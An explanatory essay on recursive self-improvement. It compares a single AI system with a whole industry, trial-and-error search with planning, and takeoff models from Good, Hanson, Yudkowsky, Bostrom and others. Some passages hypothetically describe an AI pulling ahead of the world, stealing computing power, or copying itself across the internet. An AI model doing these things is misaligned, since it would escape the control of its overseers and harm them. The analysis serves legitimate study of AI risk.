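# Self-improvement by a single AI system or by a whole industry, and the place of trial-and-error search in AI development

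## How AI improves AI, and the two questions in dispute

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now do part of the research and development that improves AI. AI can therefore help to build better AI, which then helps to build still better AI, a loop researchers call recursive self-improvement. People disagree about how fast this loop can run, and much of the disagreement comes from two questions. The first is whether a single AI system that shares everything it learns could improve itself faster than an industry of separate firms and specialised systems improves together. The second is whether developers, human or machine, can plan better designs from understanding or must keep finding them by trying large numbers of candidates.

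### From an idea to a better model

Most improvements to an AI model pass through five steps.

1. Someone proposes a change, for instance a new rule for adjusting the model during training.
2. They test the change at small scale, on a model that costs little to train.
3. They look at the result and keep the change or drop it.
4. They build the surviving changes into a full training run, which for a leading model can occupy a large data centre for weeks or months.
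5. The developer releases the finished model, which then helps with the next round of proposals and tests.

A machine can already repeat the first three steps with little help if someone gives it a score to aim at. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by the American developer Anthropic, describes a test the company runs on every new version of its model Claude. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make that code run faster without failing a set of correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and starts again. By Anthropic's own measurements, Claude Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times faster on average in April 2026, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. But people had set the goal and the measure of success beforehand, and on Anthropic's account humans were still better at choosing which problems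 matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach.

The full training run is harder to hand over to AI. It costs too much to repeat hundreds of times, and a change that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. Anthropic reports a project in which its agents designed every experiment themselves and did very well at small scale, but the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. A full run also needs several kinds of specialist. The Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* lists systems engineers who scale up toy models, people who find or generate new training data, and safety teams who check the results. Some of that work is very different from coding. For example, it may be some time before an AI can negotiate for a collection of undigitised scientific papers.

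People also decide when a model moves to its next stage. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was delaying the next stage of its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

The word "self" in self-improvement is a little misleading here, because an AI system that works through these steps is mostly building a successor. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) lists several other routes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, including AI that adjusts its own internal numbers, AI that rewrites its harness (the software around a model that gives it tools and instructions), and AI that designs better chips for later models to run on. Changing a harness might take hours, while developing a new generation of chips takes years.

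### What counts as recursive self-improvement

The British statistician I. J. Good made the classic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

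Whether recursive self-improvement has already begun depends on whether the term is used loosely or strictly. Ord deliberately uses it loosely, to include cases where humans still do almost all of the work, cases where AI does all of it, and cases where the gains quickly fizzle out. In this sense, recursive self-improvement began several years ago. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) that people have long used one generation of models to write code for the systems that produce the next.

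Recursive self-improvement in the strict sense leaves no work for humans. In its *Technical primer* of November 2026, the AI Security Institute, a British government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, gives "recursive self-improvement" as the usual name for full automation. It uses "AI R&D automation" for the growing delegation of research to machines that is under way now. Anthropic also uses the strict sense, and says that the world is not there yet. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an outside review written for the American research organisation RAND, likewise found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. By Anthropic's count, however, Claude now leads 26% of the company's model research under human supervision. Two executives may therefore agree on the facts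 even if one says that recursive self-improvement has begun and the other says that it is years away.

A team made up largely of economists found the term too muddled to build on. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define four narrower things in its place:

- A feedback loop exists when the outputs of a system today become inputs to it tomorrow. Most technologies arguably have some.
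- R&D automatability means that AI can, on its own, make technical improvements at least as good as those of human researchers and at the same cost. People might still do the work, because of regulation or slow adoption.
- Self-sustaining acceleration means that AI systems are enough to speed up progress in AI without any growth in inputs from outside, such as human labour or the computing power used for training.
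- An intelligence explosion, in their mathematical sense, means that AI capabilities go to infinity in a finite time.

That last definition describes the behaviour of an equation. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects to reach an actual infinity. The claim is that such a curve might fit well for a while before something stops it.

Separating the four reveals a gap in Good's argument. Cunningham and colleagues show that a machine that can do the design work need not lead to an explosion, as Good assumed it would. If each new idea is harder to find than the last, or some other input runs short, a laboratory could automate all of its research and its progress could still slow down. Acceleration could also begin while people are still doing some of the work, since the definition requires only that the amount of human labour be fixed, not that it be zero.

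Good also said little about who would do the designing or how. He wrote of a single machine and never compared it with the many firms and systems that would be improving alongside it. On method, he thought that designing the first ultraintelligent machine would require a better understanding of the human brain, human thought, or both.

### Who does the improving

Writers who say that "AI" will improve itself can mean any of four units, and their arguments go wrong if the writers switch units partway through.

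The smallest case is a single program, running on fixed hardware, that looks for upgrades to its own software. The forum post *Why AI may not foom* models this case. It assumes that a system with twice the hardware finds upgrades about twice as fast, because it can split the search into parallel parts, and then considers what happens as the easy upgrades run out.

A developer could also run many copies of one AI system in parallel to do AI research. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, estimates that only thousands of people work in frontier AI research today. Automation could add the equivalent of millions more. For the dispute over single systems, the number of copies matters less than whether they share what they learn. A million copies count as a single system in this dispute if they work under one direction and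 each has access to every result, but not if different customers run them for different ends.

The third unit is one developer with its staff, tools, chips and models. Nearly all of today's evidence is about this unit. When Anthropic reports how much of its research Claude leads, it is measuring a company where people and Claude work together, so the figure is little evidence of what Claude would achieve alone.

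The largest unit is the industry, which consists of all the firms, laboratories and specialised systems that improve AI separately while trading with, copying and competing against each other. An industry can improve itself even if no system inside it does. For example, one firm's AI designs a faster chip, another's writes better training code, and a third firm buys both and trains a stronger model.

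The choice of unit, a single AI system or a whole industry, shapes what people expect of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In a local takeoff, this happens inside one project while the rest of the world lags. The economist Robin Hanson described the scenario as its believers see it, in a passage that Muehlhauser reproduces on his website. In this scenario, a small team and its AI system start with resources that are tiny on a global scale. They find a big innovation in software architecture, which quickly leads them to several related ones. Eventually they outdo the rest of the world combined at key tasks of theft or innovation, even though the rest of the world has its own AI systems and is trying hard throughout.

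In a long written debate in 2008, Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued over how likely a single AI project is to "go foom", the field's slang for a sudden local explosion in capability. Yudkowsky took the possibility seriously. The alternative is a takeoff that many parts of society go through together. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014) describes this softer takeoff as more likely, but does not rule out a single project going foom.

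A large part of the case for the single system is that it would avoid redundancy, meaning research that is repeated because people or machines do not share results or direction. Suppose that three firms have the same idea for a new training method. Each spends a month of its engineers' time and a thousand hours on its chips, finds that the method fails, and does not tell the others. The industry has tested the method three times, when a single system would have tested it once. Economists call the wider problem the "stepping on toes" effect. As Ord explains it, doubling the number of researchers working at the same time less than doubles their output, because of duplication and poor coordination. Some of the growth models he reviews apply the same discount to AI labour. That seems right, since copies of one model probably have similar ideas, and without a common record of results they would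 repeat each other's failures just as firms do.

### Searching for a design and planning one

The second question is about method. *When AI starts writing itself*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, describes much of AI research as painstaking and iterative work, in which people adjust settings, run thousands of tests and compare the outputs. One of those settings is the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes a model's internal numbers. If the rate is too high, training overshoots and may fail, and if it is too low, training is very slow.

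A researcher who needs a learning rate for a new model could draw twenty values at random between 0.00001 and 0.1, train a small model with each, and keep the value that did best (the numbers here are illustrative). This is random search, because the result of one trial doesn't influence the next. Or she could try 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01, see that the middle value did best, and choose her next values close to it. This is guided search, in which knowledge or earlier results shape the next candidates. Both are forms of trial-and-error search, because she makes candidates, tests them and keeps the best.

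If she were planning, she would work out the best learning rate before testing anything, using a theory of how training behaves or a formula that predicts how the best rate changes with model size. She would still train the model, but only to check her answer.

The line between guided search and planning is blurry. Her formula may come from hundreds of trials that other people ran years ago, and a search guided so well that it succeeds on the second attempt hardly differs from a plan. It is better to treat the dispute as one of degree, about how many trials a good new design requires and how far understanding can reduce that number.

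An older forum post, *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, contrasted discovery through "random mutations", which can turn up things nobody knew to look for, with goal-directed research inside known conceptual bounds. It asked how much of an advantage goal-directed research really has over random discovery.

According to the Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*, Rikiya Takehi of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and his collaborators claimed in November 2026 that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra could directly edit the weights, or internal numbers, of other AI models. It repaired a known bug in a small language model and raised that model's score on a maths test sixfold. Developers ordinarily set the conditions and let good weights emerge, a process that resembles natural selection, while these edits looked more like genetic engineering.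 The edited models were thousands of times smaller than Astra, though. Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford University who was not involved in the work, thinks Astra probably had this ability only because its training included earlier experiments of the same kind, led by humans. If he is right, Astra's apparent planning relied on trials that other people had already run.

### Four possible futures

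Each question has two broad answers, which makes four combinations.

| | Better designs come mostly from trial-and-error search | Better designs come mostly from planning |
|---|---|---|
| **A single system improves faster** | One project pulls ahead because its copies pool every result and repeat little, but it can go only as fast as its chips can run experiments. | One project works out a run of better designs with few tests, and may leave everyone behind before rivals can react. |
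| **The industry improves faster** | Many firms test different ideas and copy whatever works, so AI improves across the board and leads stay short. | Understanding replaces most experiments but spreads from firm to firm, so progress is fast and no one firm gets far ahead. |

Hanson's version of the local explosion, in which one big innovation makes others possible, mostly fits the case of a single system that plans. *Why AI may not foom* considers a single system that searches by trial and error.

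The answer to the second question may seem to settle the first. On this reasoning, the cleverest system wins on its own if designs come from insight, but if they come from trials, whoever runs the most trials wins, and an industry always runs more than any one of its members.

Neither inference holds. Insight can be easy to copy. A formula for the learning rate fits on one line, and once a firm publishes it or an employee takes it to a competitor, every rival can plan as well as the inventor. The number of trials is also a poor measure of how much has been learned, because some may be repeats. Suppose that ten firms run 100 experiments each, and that 700 of the 1,000 only repeat what another firm has already tried. The industry then has the results of 300 distinct experiments. A single system that ran 400 without repeating any would produce more distinct results with less than half the computing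 power.

The inference also fails in the other direction. A project might pull far ahead of the rest of the world because it had a better theory of how AI systems learn, or simply because it had more chips to test its guesses on. An outsider could not tell which from the size of the lead.

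## The case that a single system could pull ahead

Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known case for a local takeoff in his 2008 debate with Hanson. Byrnes (2025) recalls in *Foom & Doom 1* that, in the version commonly discussed a decade or two ago, the takeoff lasts only days, weeks or perhaps months and uses very little computing power. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later added a simple formula to the discussion in *Superintelligence* (2014).

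The case depends on two claims. The first is that an AI that improves AI could sharply speed up its own progress. The second is that the gains would stay inside one project long enough to leave everyone else behind. Someone can accept the first claim and reject the second.

### Rewriting the thing that does the rewriting

Yudkowsky argues, in posts collected in Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), that an AI improving AI would differ from people using tools to make better tools because it would change a different layer of the process. He describes five layers. The lowest is a particular problem, such as building a bridge. The next is knowledge, such as how much weight steel can bear, followed by knowledge about how to gain knowledge, such as the methods of science. The fourth is the brain's own algorithms, and the highest is natural selection, which produced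 the brain. A change near the top affects everything below it, but nearly all human progress has happened in the lower three layers. Farming and science gave the world more thinkers with better methods, while leaving the brain much as it was ten thousand years ago.

Now suppose a programmer asks a capable AI for a better way to store and retrieve memories. This is an ordinary programming task, but the AI stores its own memories by the old method, so it can install the new one in itself and start the next task with a better memory. In this way, its work at the bottom layer changes the layer that shapes how it thinks.

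Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to reinvesting the interest on a bond. Someone who spends the $10 of interest each year sees the total received rise in a straight line, while someone who buys more bonds with it gets compound growth. He argued that past trends may be a poor guide to a world with this feedback loop, because they come from a world without it. He didn't think anyone could predict a real AI with equations this simple.

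A closed loop can still stop improving. *Recursion, Magic*, one of Yudkowsky's posts in the debate, considers an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster without changing what they do. If programmers run it on its own code, it gets faster once and then stops improving. A compiler that normally runs out of time before it has tried every speed-up would do slightly better. In his example, it becomes 20% faster, then 24%, then 24.8%, with each gain a fifth of the one before, and levels off at 25%.

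He calls this ratio k, a letter borrowed from nuclear physics. In a pile of uranium, k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. In self-improvement, it is roughly how much further improvement each improvement brings. The process keeps growing if k is above 1 and dies away if k is below 1, as it does for the compiler, whose k is 0.2.

EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s, came closer. It worked by rules of thumb and could rewrite them, including the rules for rewriting rules. It became champion at the war game Traveller without having played a human before. Then it stopped improving, even though Lenat helped prune its rules. Yudkowsky blames a lack of insight, meaning the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of a search. One commenter on the post replied that all insights eventually run out too.

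From cases like these, Yudkowsky concluded that a self-improving AI should either stall or explode. A gradual takeoff would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate, which he thought very unlikely. On this view, I. J. Good's explosion would begin once the AI could do AI research as people do. The claim that the AI should either stall or explode looks weak, because the world economy also reinvests what it produces and has grown roughly exponentially for decades without doing either. Yudkowsky (2013) later listed a k only slightly above 1 as one of three positions worth considering in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*.

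The same work shows that the speed of growth depends on how long each round takes, as well as on k. The first man-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, had a k of 1.0006 and doubled its neutrons every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because it depended on a small share of neutrons that arrive late. If all the neutrons had arrived immediately, with the same k, they would have doubled every tenth of a second. An AI that improves by rewriting its software could likewise complete many rounds of improvement in the time a project that needs new chip factories takes to complete one.

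### Why Engelbart's programme was not recursive enough

Hanson asked why a self-improving AI was any more plausible than a firm that privately improves its own tools until it can dominate the world. The closest real example he could find was Douglas Engelbart, the American engineer whose team showed the computer mouse to the public in 1968. Engelbart's *Augmenting Human Intellect* had proposed using technology to help people understand complex situations and solve problems. His team could use those tools to build the next ones, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed.

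Yudkowsky called Engelbart's programme insufficiently recursive, for two reasons. The first is that the tools barely affected the work that mattered. If Engelbart expected easier editing to make writers 20% more productive, but overestimated tenfold how much of their effort went into struggling with the typewriter, the true gain would be 2%. Most of the effort goes into thinking of good sentences and arguments, which happens in the brain, and software could not rewrite the brain.

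The other reason is that a small group makes only a small part of the progress it uses. Engelbart's team needed other people's chips, electricity and science. If a group creates 1% of the progress it relies on and becomes 50% better at its share, its overall progress speeds up by 0.5%. Yudkowsky thought a gain of this size would be too small to notice. He argued that a project can pull ahead of the rest of the world only if it takes over most of the work that drives its progress.

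Hanson objected in the comments that computers had surely made office workers more than 10% more productive, and asked why only changes to a mind's design should count as recursive. Yudkowsky answered that the relevant gains are those used to make still better tools, and that most office work doesn't produce such tools.

That is a fair answer, but the 1% calculation also applies to an AI project. A system that did all of its own programming would still depend on the outside world for chips and power. In his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky accepted that a software group has this problem, but he thought molecular nanotechnology, machines that build things atom by atom, might one day let a project make its own hardware and energy. As an illustration, suppose that the parts of progress simply add up. A project responsible for half of the progress it uses could double its overall pace by becoming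 three times as good at its half, while one responsible for 1% would have to become about a hundred times as good.

### What a single system would gain

Most of the case for one system over many comes down to five advantages:

- Speed buys calendar time. In 2008 Yudkowsky compared processors that ran two billion steps a second with neurons that fire about a hundred times a second. If anyone learned to run high-quality thinking on such chips, a year's thought might take far less than a year.
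- Copying buys labour. A second copy of a trained AI researcher needs chips, but no years of education. The brains of humans' ancestors grew about fivefold in five million years, while a successful AI might spread onto 5,000 times as much hardware in five minutes.
- Instant sharing buys connections between ideas. A thousand scientists who have between them read every paper in a field, and who talk to each other, can still miss a link that one mind with all the papers in its memory would see. Yudkowsky's comparison is that four chimpanzees don't add up to one human.
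- Freedom from bargaining buys quicker and more coherent decisions. In one story he tells, 43 people at Microsoft had a say in the shutdown menu of Windows Vista. They argued for over a year and produced a couple of hundred lines of code. He tells it to show that great designers are rare, but it is also a good example of what bargaining costs.
- The absence of secrets between its parts buys less redundancy, since rival projects may hide their methods from each other, as hedge funds do.

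The first two would help anyone who has a capable AI, so they are weak evidence that a single system would win. The last three come from unity, so they last only while the system stays united as it grows. A very large system might not be able to move information internally fast enough, and might split into parts with their own goals. There is also little direct evidence. Yudkowsky pointed out that nobody has compared a hundred humans with one mind whose brain is fifty times as large. He was criticising people who assume that groups do better, but the lack of evidence weakens his own case just as much.

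### When an explosion would stay in one place

Knowledge helps people produce more knowledge, but Yudkowsky argues that because it crosses borders, the leading country doesn't pull further and further ahead. When he was writing, China's economy was growing at about 8% a year and Australia's at about 3%, because China could easily import what others had already worked out. Humans' ancestors did pull away from chimpanzees, because their improved genes never entered the chimpanzee gene pool. So a takeoff is more likely to be local if improvements don't spread.

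| | Extremely local takeoff | Extremely global takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange between AIs | Designs differ too much for AIs to trade improvements cheaply | Similar designs let AIs trade improvements freely |
| Projects | A few leaders, which publish little | Very many, which gain more by selling innovations than by hiding them |
| Main source of progress | The system's own changes, after a basic advance that no rival has | The whole economy of AIs, and published research |
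| Effect of size | One system spreads over more hardware and keeps one set of goals | Large systems split into parts with separate goals |
| Small leads | A jump in ability turns a week's lead into control | Laggards catch up cheaply and leads stay small |

Very large returns could produce a single winner even if none of the other conditions held. Yudkowsky gives an example that even he finds implausible, a trick that leads to superintelligence within five seconds of its discovery. A rival would be very unlikely to find the same trick in those five seconds. In 2008 he had used a slower example, in which a hundred groups try to build microscopic machines that copy themselves and one succeeds a week before the others. By one calculation, some such machines could spread across the Earth in two days.

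He leaned towards the local extreme, mostly because he expected very large returns, and partly because the approaches to AI in 2013 were varied and incompatible. But he had moved somewhat towards Hanson's view, because open-source chess programs had improved faster once their developers shared algorithms. He also thought the balance might be close enough for policy to tip it.

His main reason for the second claim, that gains stay local, is therefore a strong version of the first, that the returns would be huge. Anyone who doubts this has much less reason to expect one project to win.

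### How capable the system would have to be

Yudkowsky thinks an intelligence explosion requires far less than Good's machine, which beats people at every intellectual task. A system could be excellent at designing AI and still be poor at, say, charming people.

His low end was improved optimising compilers and genetic algorithms, which are programs that mutate and recombine designs and keep the best. These have not led to runaway self-improvement. His high end was a "fast parallel von Neumann", an AI with the ability of the mathematician John von Neumann that explores computer science more deeply and widely than any human designers have. If that system couldn't build something better than itself, people couldn't either. His median guess was between the two, well short of the von Neumann.

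The range is wide because intelligence and the amount of search can partly substitute for each other. Natural selection has no foresight, but by one estimate it went through between 10^30 and 10^40 organisms before it produced humans. Human engineers try far fewer designs but choose them far better. An AI less clever than a human computer scientist might still take off if it tried many more changes and used each success to look for the next.

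Yudkowsky also took the opposite possibility seriously. Mice would presumably be hopeless at redesigning mice, and an AI might similarly contribute almost nothing to its own design until it could do computer science about as well as people. New systems also keep setting records for their mix of intelligence and search without starting an intelligence explosion, so he put the chance that the next record would start one at much less than 50%. Laplace's rule of succession, which he mentions, gives a chance of one in n + 2 after n uneventful tries, or one in twelve after ten.

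### Bostrom's formula and three kinds of growth

*Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's summary of Bostrom's chapter on the speed of takeoff, gives his formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, whether from people or from the system itself. Recalcitrance is how hard it is to make the system smarter. Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days.

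In the formula dI/dt = O/R, I is intelligence, O is optimisation power and R is recalcitrance. Three assumptions about O and R give three very different curves.

1. People supply constant effort and recalcitrance stays the same. Then dI/dt = c, where c is a constant, and I = I₀ + ct, where I₀ is the starting level. This is a straight line.
2. The system does the work, so effort is proportional to its intelligence, and recalcitrance stays the same. Then dI/dt = gI, and I = I₀e^(gt). This is exponential growth, with a fixed doubling time of about 0.69/g.
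3. Effort is proportional to intelligence, and recalcitrance falls in proportion as intelligence rises. One factor of I comes from the extra effort and another from the easier problem, so dI/dt = hI². The solution is I = I₀/(1 − hI₀t), which goes to infinity when t reaches 1/(hI₀).

On the third curve, a system that starts at a level of 10 and initially grows at 10% a year (so h is 0.01) reaches 20 after 5 years, 40 after another 2.5, and 80 after another 1.25. Each doubling takes half as long as the last, so infinitely many of them fit into ten years. The exponential curve with the same starting level and initial growth rate has only reached about 27 by then.

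The shape of the curve depends on recalcitrance, which has no agreed unit. If recalcitrance falls for a while and then levels off, the third curve becomes an ordinary exponential. If it rises in proportion to intelligence, it cancels the extra effort and growth is a straight line again. The formula helps show where people disagree, but it can't determine which curve is right.

A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* thought Bostrom gave weak reasons for expecting low recalcitrance. The main ones were "overhangs", stocks of hardware or written material that a system could suddenly exploit. The commenter thought that developers had probably used these up already, and that each could give only one boost. The argument for a fast takeoff would then have to depend on an enormous increase in optimisation power.

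### The objection that constants matter

Brian Tomasik, in his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, accepts that exponential growth eventually overtakes linear growth, but asks how long that takes. If human effort is large and the system's own growth rate is small, people could stay ahead for a long time.

Suppose that people and a self-improving system both start at a level of 10. People add 10 a year, while the system grows at 10% a year, compounded continuously. These numbers are illustrative and are not Tomasik's.

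| Years | People add 10 a year | System grows at 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 110 | 27 |
| 20 | 210 | 74 |
| 30 | 310 | 201 |
| 36 | 370 | 366 |
| 40 | 410 | 546 |

The system catches up after about 36 years. At 20% a year it would need only about 13.

Tomasik also gives a reason to expect the system's growth rate to start low. Improving something far less able than yourself is usually easier than improving an equal. In 2014, people were working on programs much simpler than themselves, so he argued that AI should, if anything, have been "exploding" already. A human-level AI would have to improve something as smart as itself, with no better mind to learn from. He compares it to a market leader, which has to invent new products while its competitors can study the ones it sells.

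This is a good objection to the idea that something special happens once AI reaches the human level. But greater ability helps only if the designer knows how to pass it on. A possible answer from Hanson and Yudkowsky's debate is that people can't see the algorithms their own brains run, so they can't simply copy them into a machine. An AI with access to its own code would at least know what it was trying to improve.

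The table also understates how quickly the system could improve, because it assumes that people stop work when the system starts. If both contribute to the same AI, dI/dt = 10 + 0.1I. The level passes 100 after about six years, and from then on the system contributes more than the people do.

Tomasik also doubts several of Bostrom's reasons for expecting a sudden jump. He found few cases in which a single insight transformed a technology, and nuclear weapons were perhaps the closest. He doesn't expect an AI to leap ahead by suddenly learning to read the internet, since weaker versions would have read it already. A rush of funding might multiply the hardware by 10 or 50, but he thinks this would happen before AI reached human level.

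### The reply from speed and copying

The best reply to Tomasik is largely his own. The 36 years in the example are years of the system's work, and a machine may do that work much faster than people would. If it works ten times as fast, 10% a year becomes 100% a year and it never falls behind. At 10,000 times human speed, a figure Tomasik uses, it would finish its 36 years of work in about 32 hours, while people would add about 0.04 to their level.

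Extra hardware could also help a single AI pull ahead. Tomasik reckons that if output grows in line with speed, one human-level AI working 10,000 times as fast as a person could do the work of 10,000 engineers. He expects there to be more AI developers than that by then, but with enough hardware the AI could copy itself until it outnumbered them. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that needs fifty years to carry out its planned improvements, and then rents or steals far more computing power. Even if 10,000 times the hardware made it only ten times as fast, the improvements would take five years.

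Tomasik calls speed and copying perhaps the strongest arguments for a rapid takeoff. He adds that they may give a single large boost rather than permanently faster growth, and that any rich and technically able group close behind the leader could use them too. If so, speed and copying support the first claim much better than the second.

Bostrom replies to the second claim by arguing that the rest of the world may have more research capacity than the leading project, but most of it isn't working on that project's system. Tomasik answers with the example of Watson, the program that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. About 15 people built it in roughly four years, but they used tools that millions of others had developed. He thinks the main disagreement is over how many people a much bigger leap would take.

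A short lead could matter a lot. If the first project to reach such speeds did so a week before its nearest rival, each copy of its AI could do about 190 years of thinking in that week. But only the thinking would be 10,000 times as fast. A training run that takes a month on the available chips would still take a month, so the rival would reach the same speeds before the run finished.

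## The case that an industry improves faster than any one system

Hanson asked why one small project should improve faster than everyone else put together, though he did not deny that AI would help to improve AI. In a 2014 post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, he pointed out that a feedback loop gives a project little advantage if the same loop runs nearly as strongly outside it. A better programming tool, for example, speeds up everyone who can buy it.

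### The UberTool plan

In a 2008 thought experiment, Hanson imagined a firm called UberTool that privately improves its own tools. Its engineers use tool A to improve tool B, B to improve C, and C to improve A. UberTool might sell a few minor patents, but it keeps its main improvements to itself until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asks the reader to decide, as a venture capitalist, whether to invest in the firm. The potential return is so large that even a tiny chance of success might justify the money, but an investor would still need evidence that the chance was even that good.

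Loops of this kind are common, and they contribute to ordinary economic growth. The bursts of rapid improvement they sometimes produce usually run out quickly. In the debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson counted no more than three in human history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy for long. Yudkowsky answered that UberTool would need something on the scale of the first animal or human brains, and that a company with such a thing should be expected to have an enormous effect.

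Yudkowsky and Hanson also drew different lessons from Engelbart. Yudkowsky blamed tools that barely improved the team's own thinking. Hanson thought Engelbart already had most of the key ideas, and doubted that seeing modern software would have helped him much. Most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually build up in a large community of people who make and use them. A company that hides its tools loses most of that community's help.

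Hanson then listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor finishes ahead of the others. The gap tends to be wide if quality depends on a few crucial choices, and narrow if it depends on many small ones. It also narrows if firms buy inputs from each other, share technical standards or can see what their rivals are doing. Yudkowsky agreed with the whole list. He added another condition, how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work, and focused much of his attention on it.

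### Architecture and details

Hanson's case therefore depends on his view that a few crucial choices don't decide how good an AI system is. He sees intelligence as just the ability to do mental tasks, averaged over many tasks. Both brains and computers do these tasks by combining modules, each of which handles part of the work. A system that does well across a wide range of tasks probably needs thousands of good modules. To become much better at innovating across that range, a project would have to greatly improve thousands of modules, which Hanson considers far too much for a project the size of the one that built the first nuclear weapons.

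Hanson makes the same argument about learning. He doubts there is much useful theory of learning left to find, so he thinks a project could get far ahead only by becoming much better at hundreds of specific kinds of learning. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he adds that academic subjects often reduce to a few simple principles, while living things and industries progress through many small improvements, and he expects intelligence to progress that way too.

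Some of his evidence comes from his nine years as an AI researcher, when he never saw one reasonable architecture, or overall design, do hugely better than another. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, reproduces a longer but very compressed list of fifteen arguments, including that most research progress does not come from a few geniuses. A commenter complained that the works Hanson cites support his claims much less strongly than he suggests, and Muehlhauser agreed.

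Humans are the best counterexample. They have almost the same genes as chimpanzees, but they have spread over the whole planet while chimpanzees have become endangered, so a small change in design seems to have made an enormous difference. Hanson replies that humans won mainly by sharing culture. A slightly better brain may have been enough to let people copy each other's discoveries reliably, and the discoveries then accumulated. If he is right, the human example supports his side of the argument.

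Modern AI presents some difficulties for Hanson's view. According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, he admired Cyc, Lenat's project to enter a huge amount of knowledge into a computer by hand, whereas today's leading language models acquire knowledge by training on data. One general method now produces systems that can translate, write code and solve maths problems, without a separate project for each. But many firms use that method, so its success does not show that one firm could have kept it to itself.

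### A community of researchers

By 2007, attempts to build a program that could keep improving itself had failed for half a century. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, asked whether any kind of mind could improve without limit, and concluded that the scientific community was at least one example. Science as a whole has no obvious upper limit on what it can learn, even though each scientist has a limited memory, grows old and may get set in their ways.

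Hall was particularly worried that a lone AI could get stuck, even with unlimited time and memory. Every learner needs a bias, meaning a tendency to prefer some explanations over others, because without one it would learn far too slowly. But a strong bias can trap the learner at a local maximum, where every small change makes things worse even though a much better answer exists further away. People in a community have different biases, and one of those biases may suit the problem. Hall's example is Alfred Wegener, who argued for continental drift against the orthodoxy of his field.

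Hall concluded that self-improvement could run without limit only once there was a community of AIs, each as able as a research scientist, which would make a takeoff slower than many people imagined. Part of his reasoning now looks wrong. He expected early human-level AIs to work as secretaries and truck drivers rather than programmers, but Claude wrote more than four-fifths of the code Anthropic published in May 2026, according to the Hindustan Times.

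A community also need not be an industry. Hall himself says that anyone who can build a machine with human-level intelligence can build one that emulates the scientific community. So one developer might meet his condition with many copies of a single AI, provided that the copies thought differently enough to correct one another's mistakes.

### Trading with the world or going alone

Hall also makes a more direct argument against the single system. An AI that tried to become a world superpower by improving itself would have to outpace an economy of seven billion people, with all their natural resources and machinery. Hall argues that it would do much better to specialise, sell its services and buy what it needs, as most people do. Tomasik, who reports this argument in his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, calls it one of the more convincing arguments against foom.

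An AI might have options that ambitious people lack, such as copying itself across the internet. But Tomasik thinks a good way to do this would be to become a software product that many people want to install, which is again a form of trade.

He also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who argues that growing knowledge forces people to specialise. To lead in every area, a project would need experts in all of them, so it could not stay small. This argument is weaker against an AI than against a human team, because an AI that can master one field could perhaps copy itself and have each copy study another.

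Large firms already use their own products to improve themselves. Vinding, in *When Machines Improve Machines*, quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam on the chipmaker Intel. Intel's engineers design chips on computers, and the new chips make those computers faster, which helps with the next design. But Intel's growth slowed as it became larger. Vinding adds that such a firm is only a tiny part of the world economy and depends entirely on the rest of it. Naam's example shows that a feedback loop doesn't always lead to runaway growth, though it can't show what would happen if the chips also replaced the engineers.

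In a comment on Muehlhauser's post, Hall describes a feedback loop that involves the whole industry. Once AI starts to work, it attracts money and talent, which improve the results, and the better results attract more money. He compares this to aviation, which went from almost no funding before 1910 to scheduled international flights by the end of the 1920s without any aircraft having to design another.

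Bostrom replied that if most of the world's researchers are working on other things, the leading project's system could do most of the work on itself long before it matched the whole world's research. "Crossover" is his term for the point where the system's own work becomes the main source of its progress.

This is a good answer if the question is how soon the system would drive its own growth. But the system also has to improve faster than its rivals, and many of the people who aren't working on it are working on them. Bostrom measures the system against a "civilization baseline", the combined intellectual ability of humanity today. As Hanson noted on Overcoming Bias, this baseline is flat, which assumes that everyone else's tools hardly improve during the takeoff. A system that passed it would be more capable than humanity is today, but humanity might have become more capable by then.

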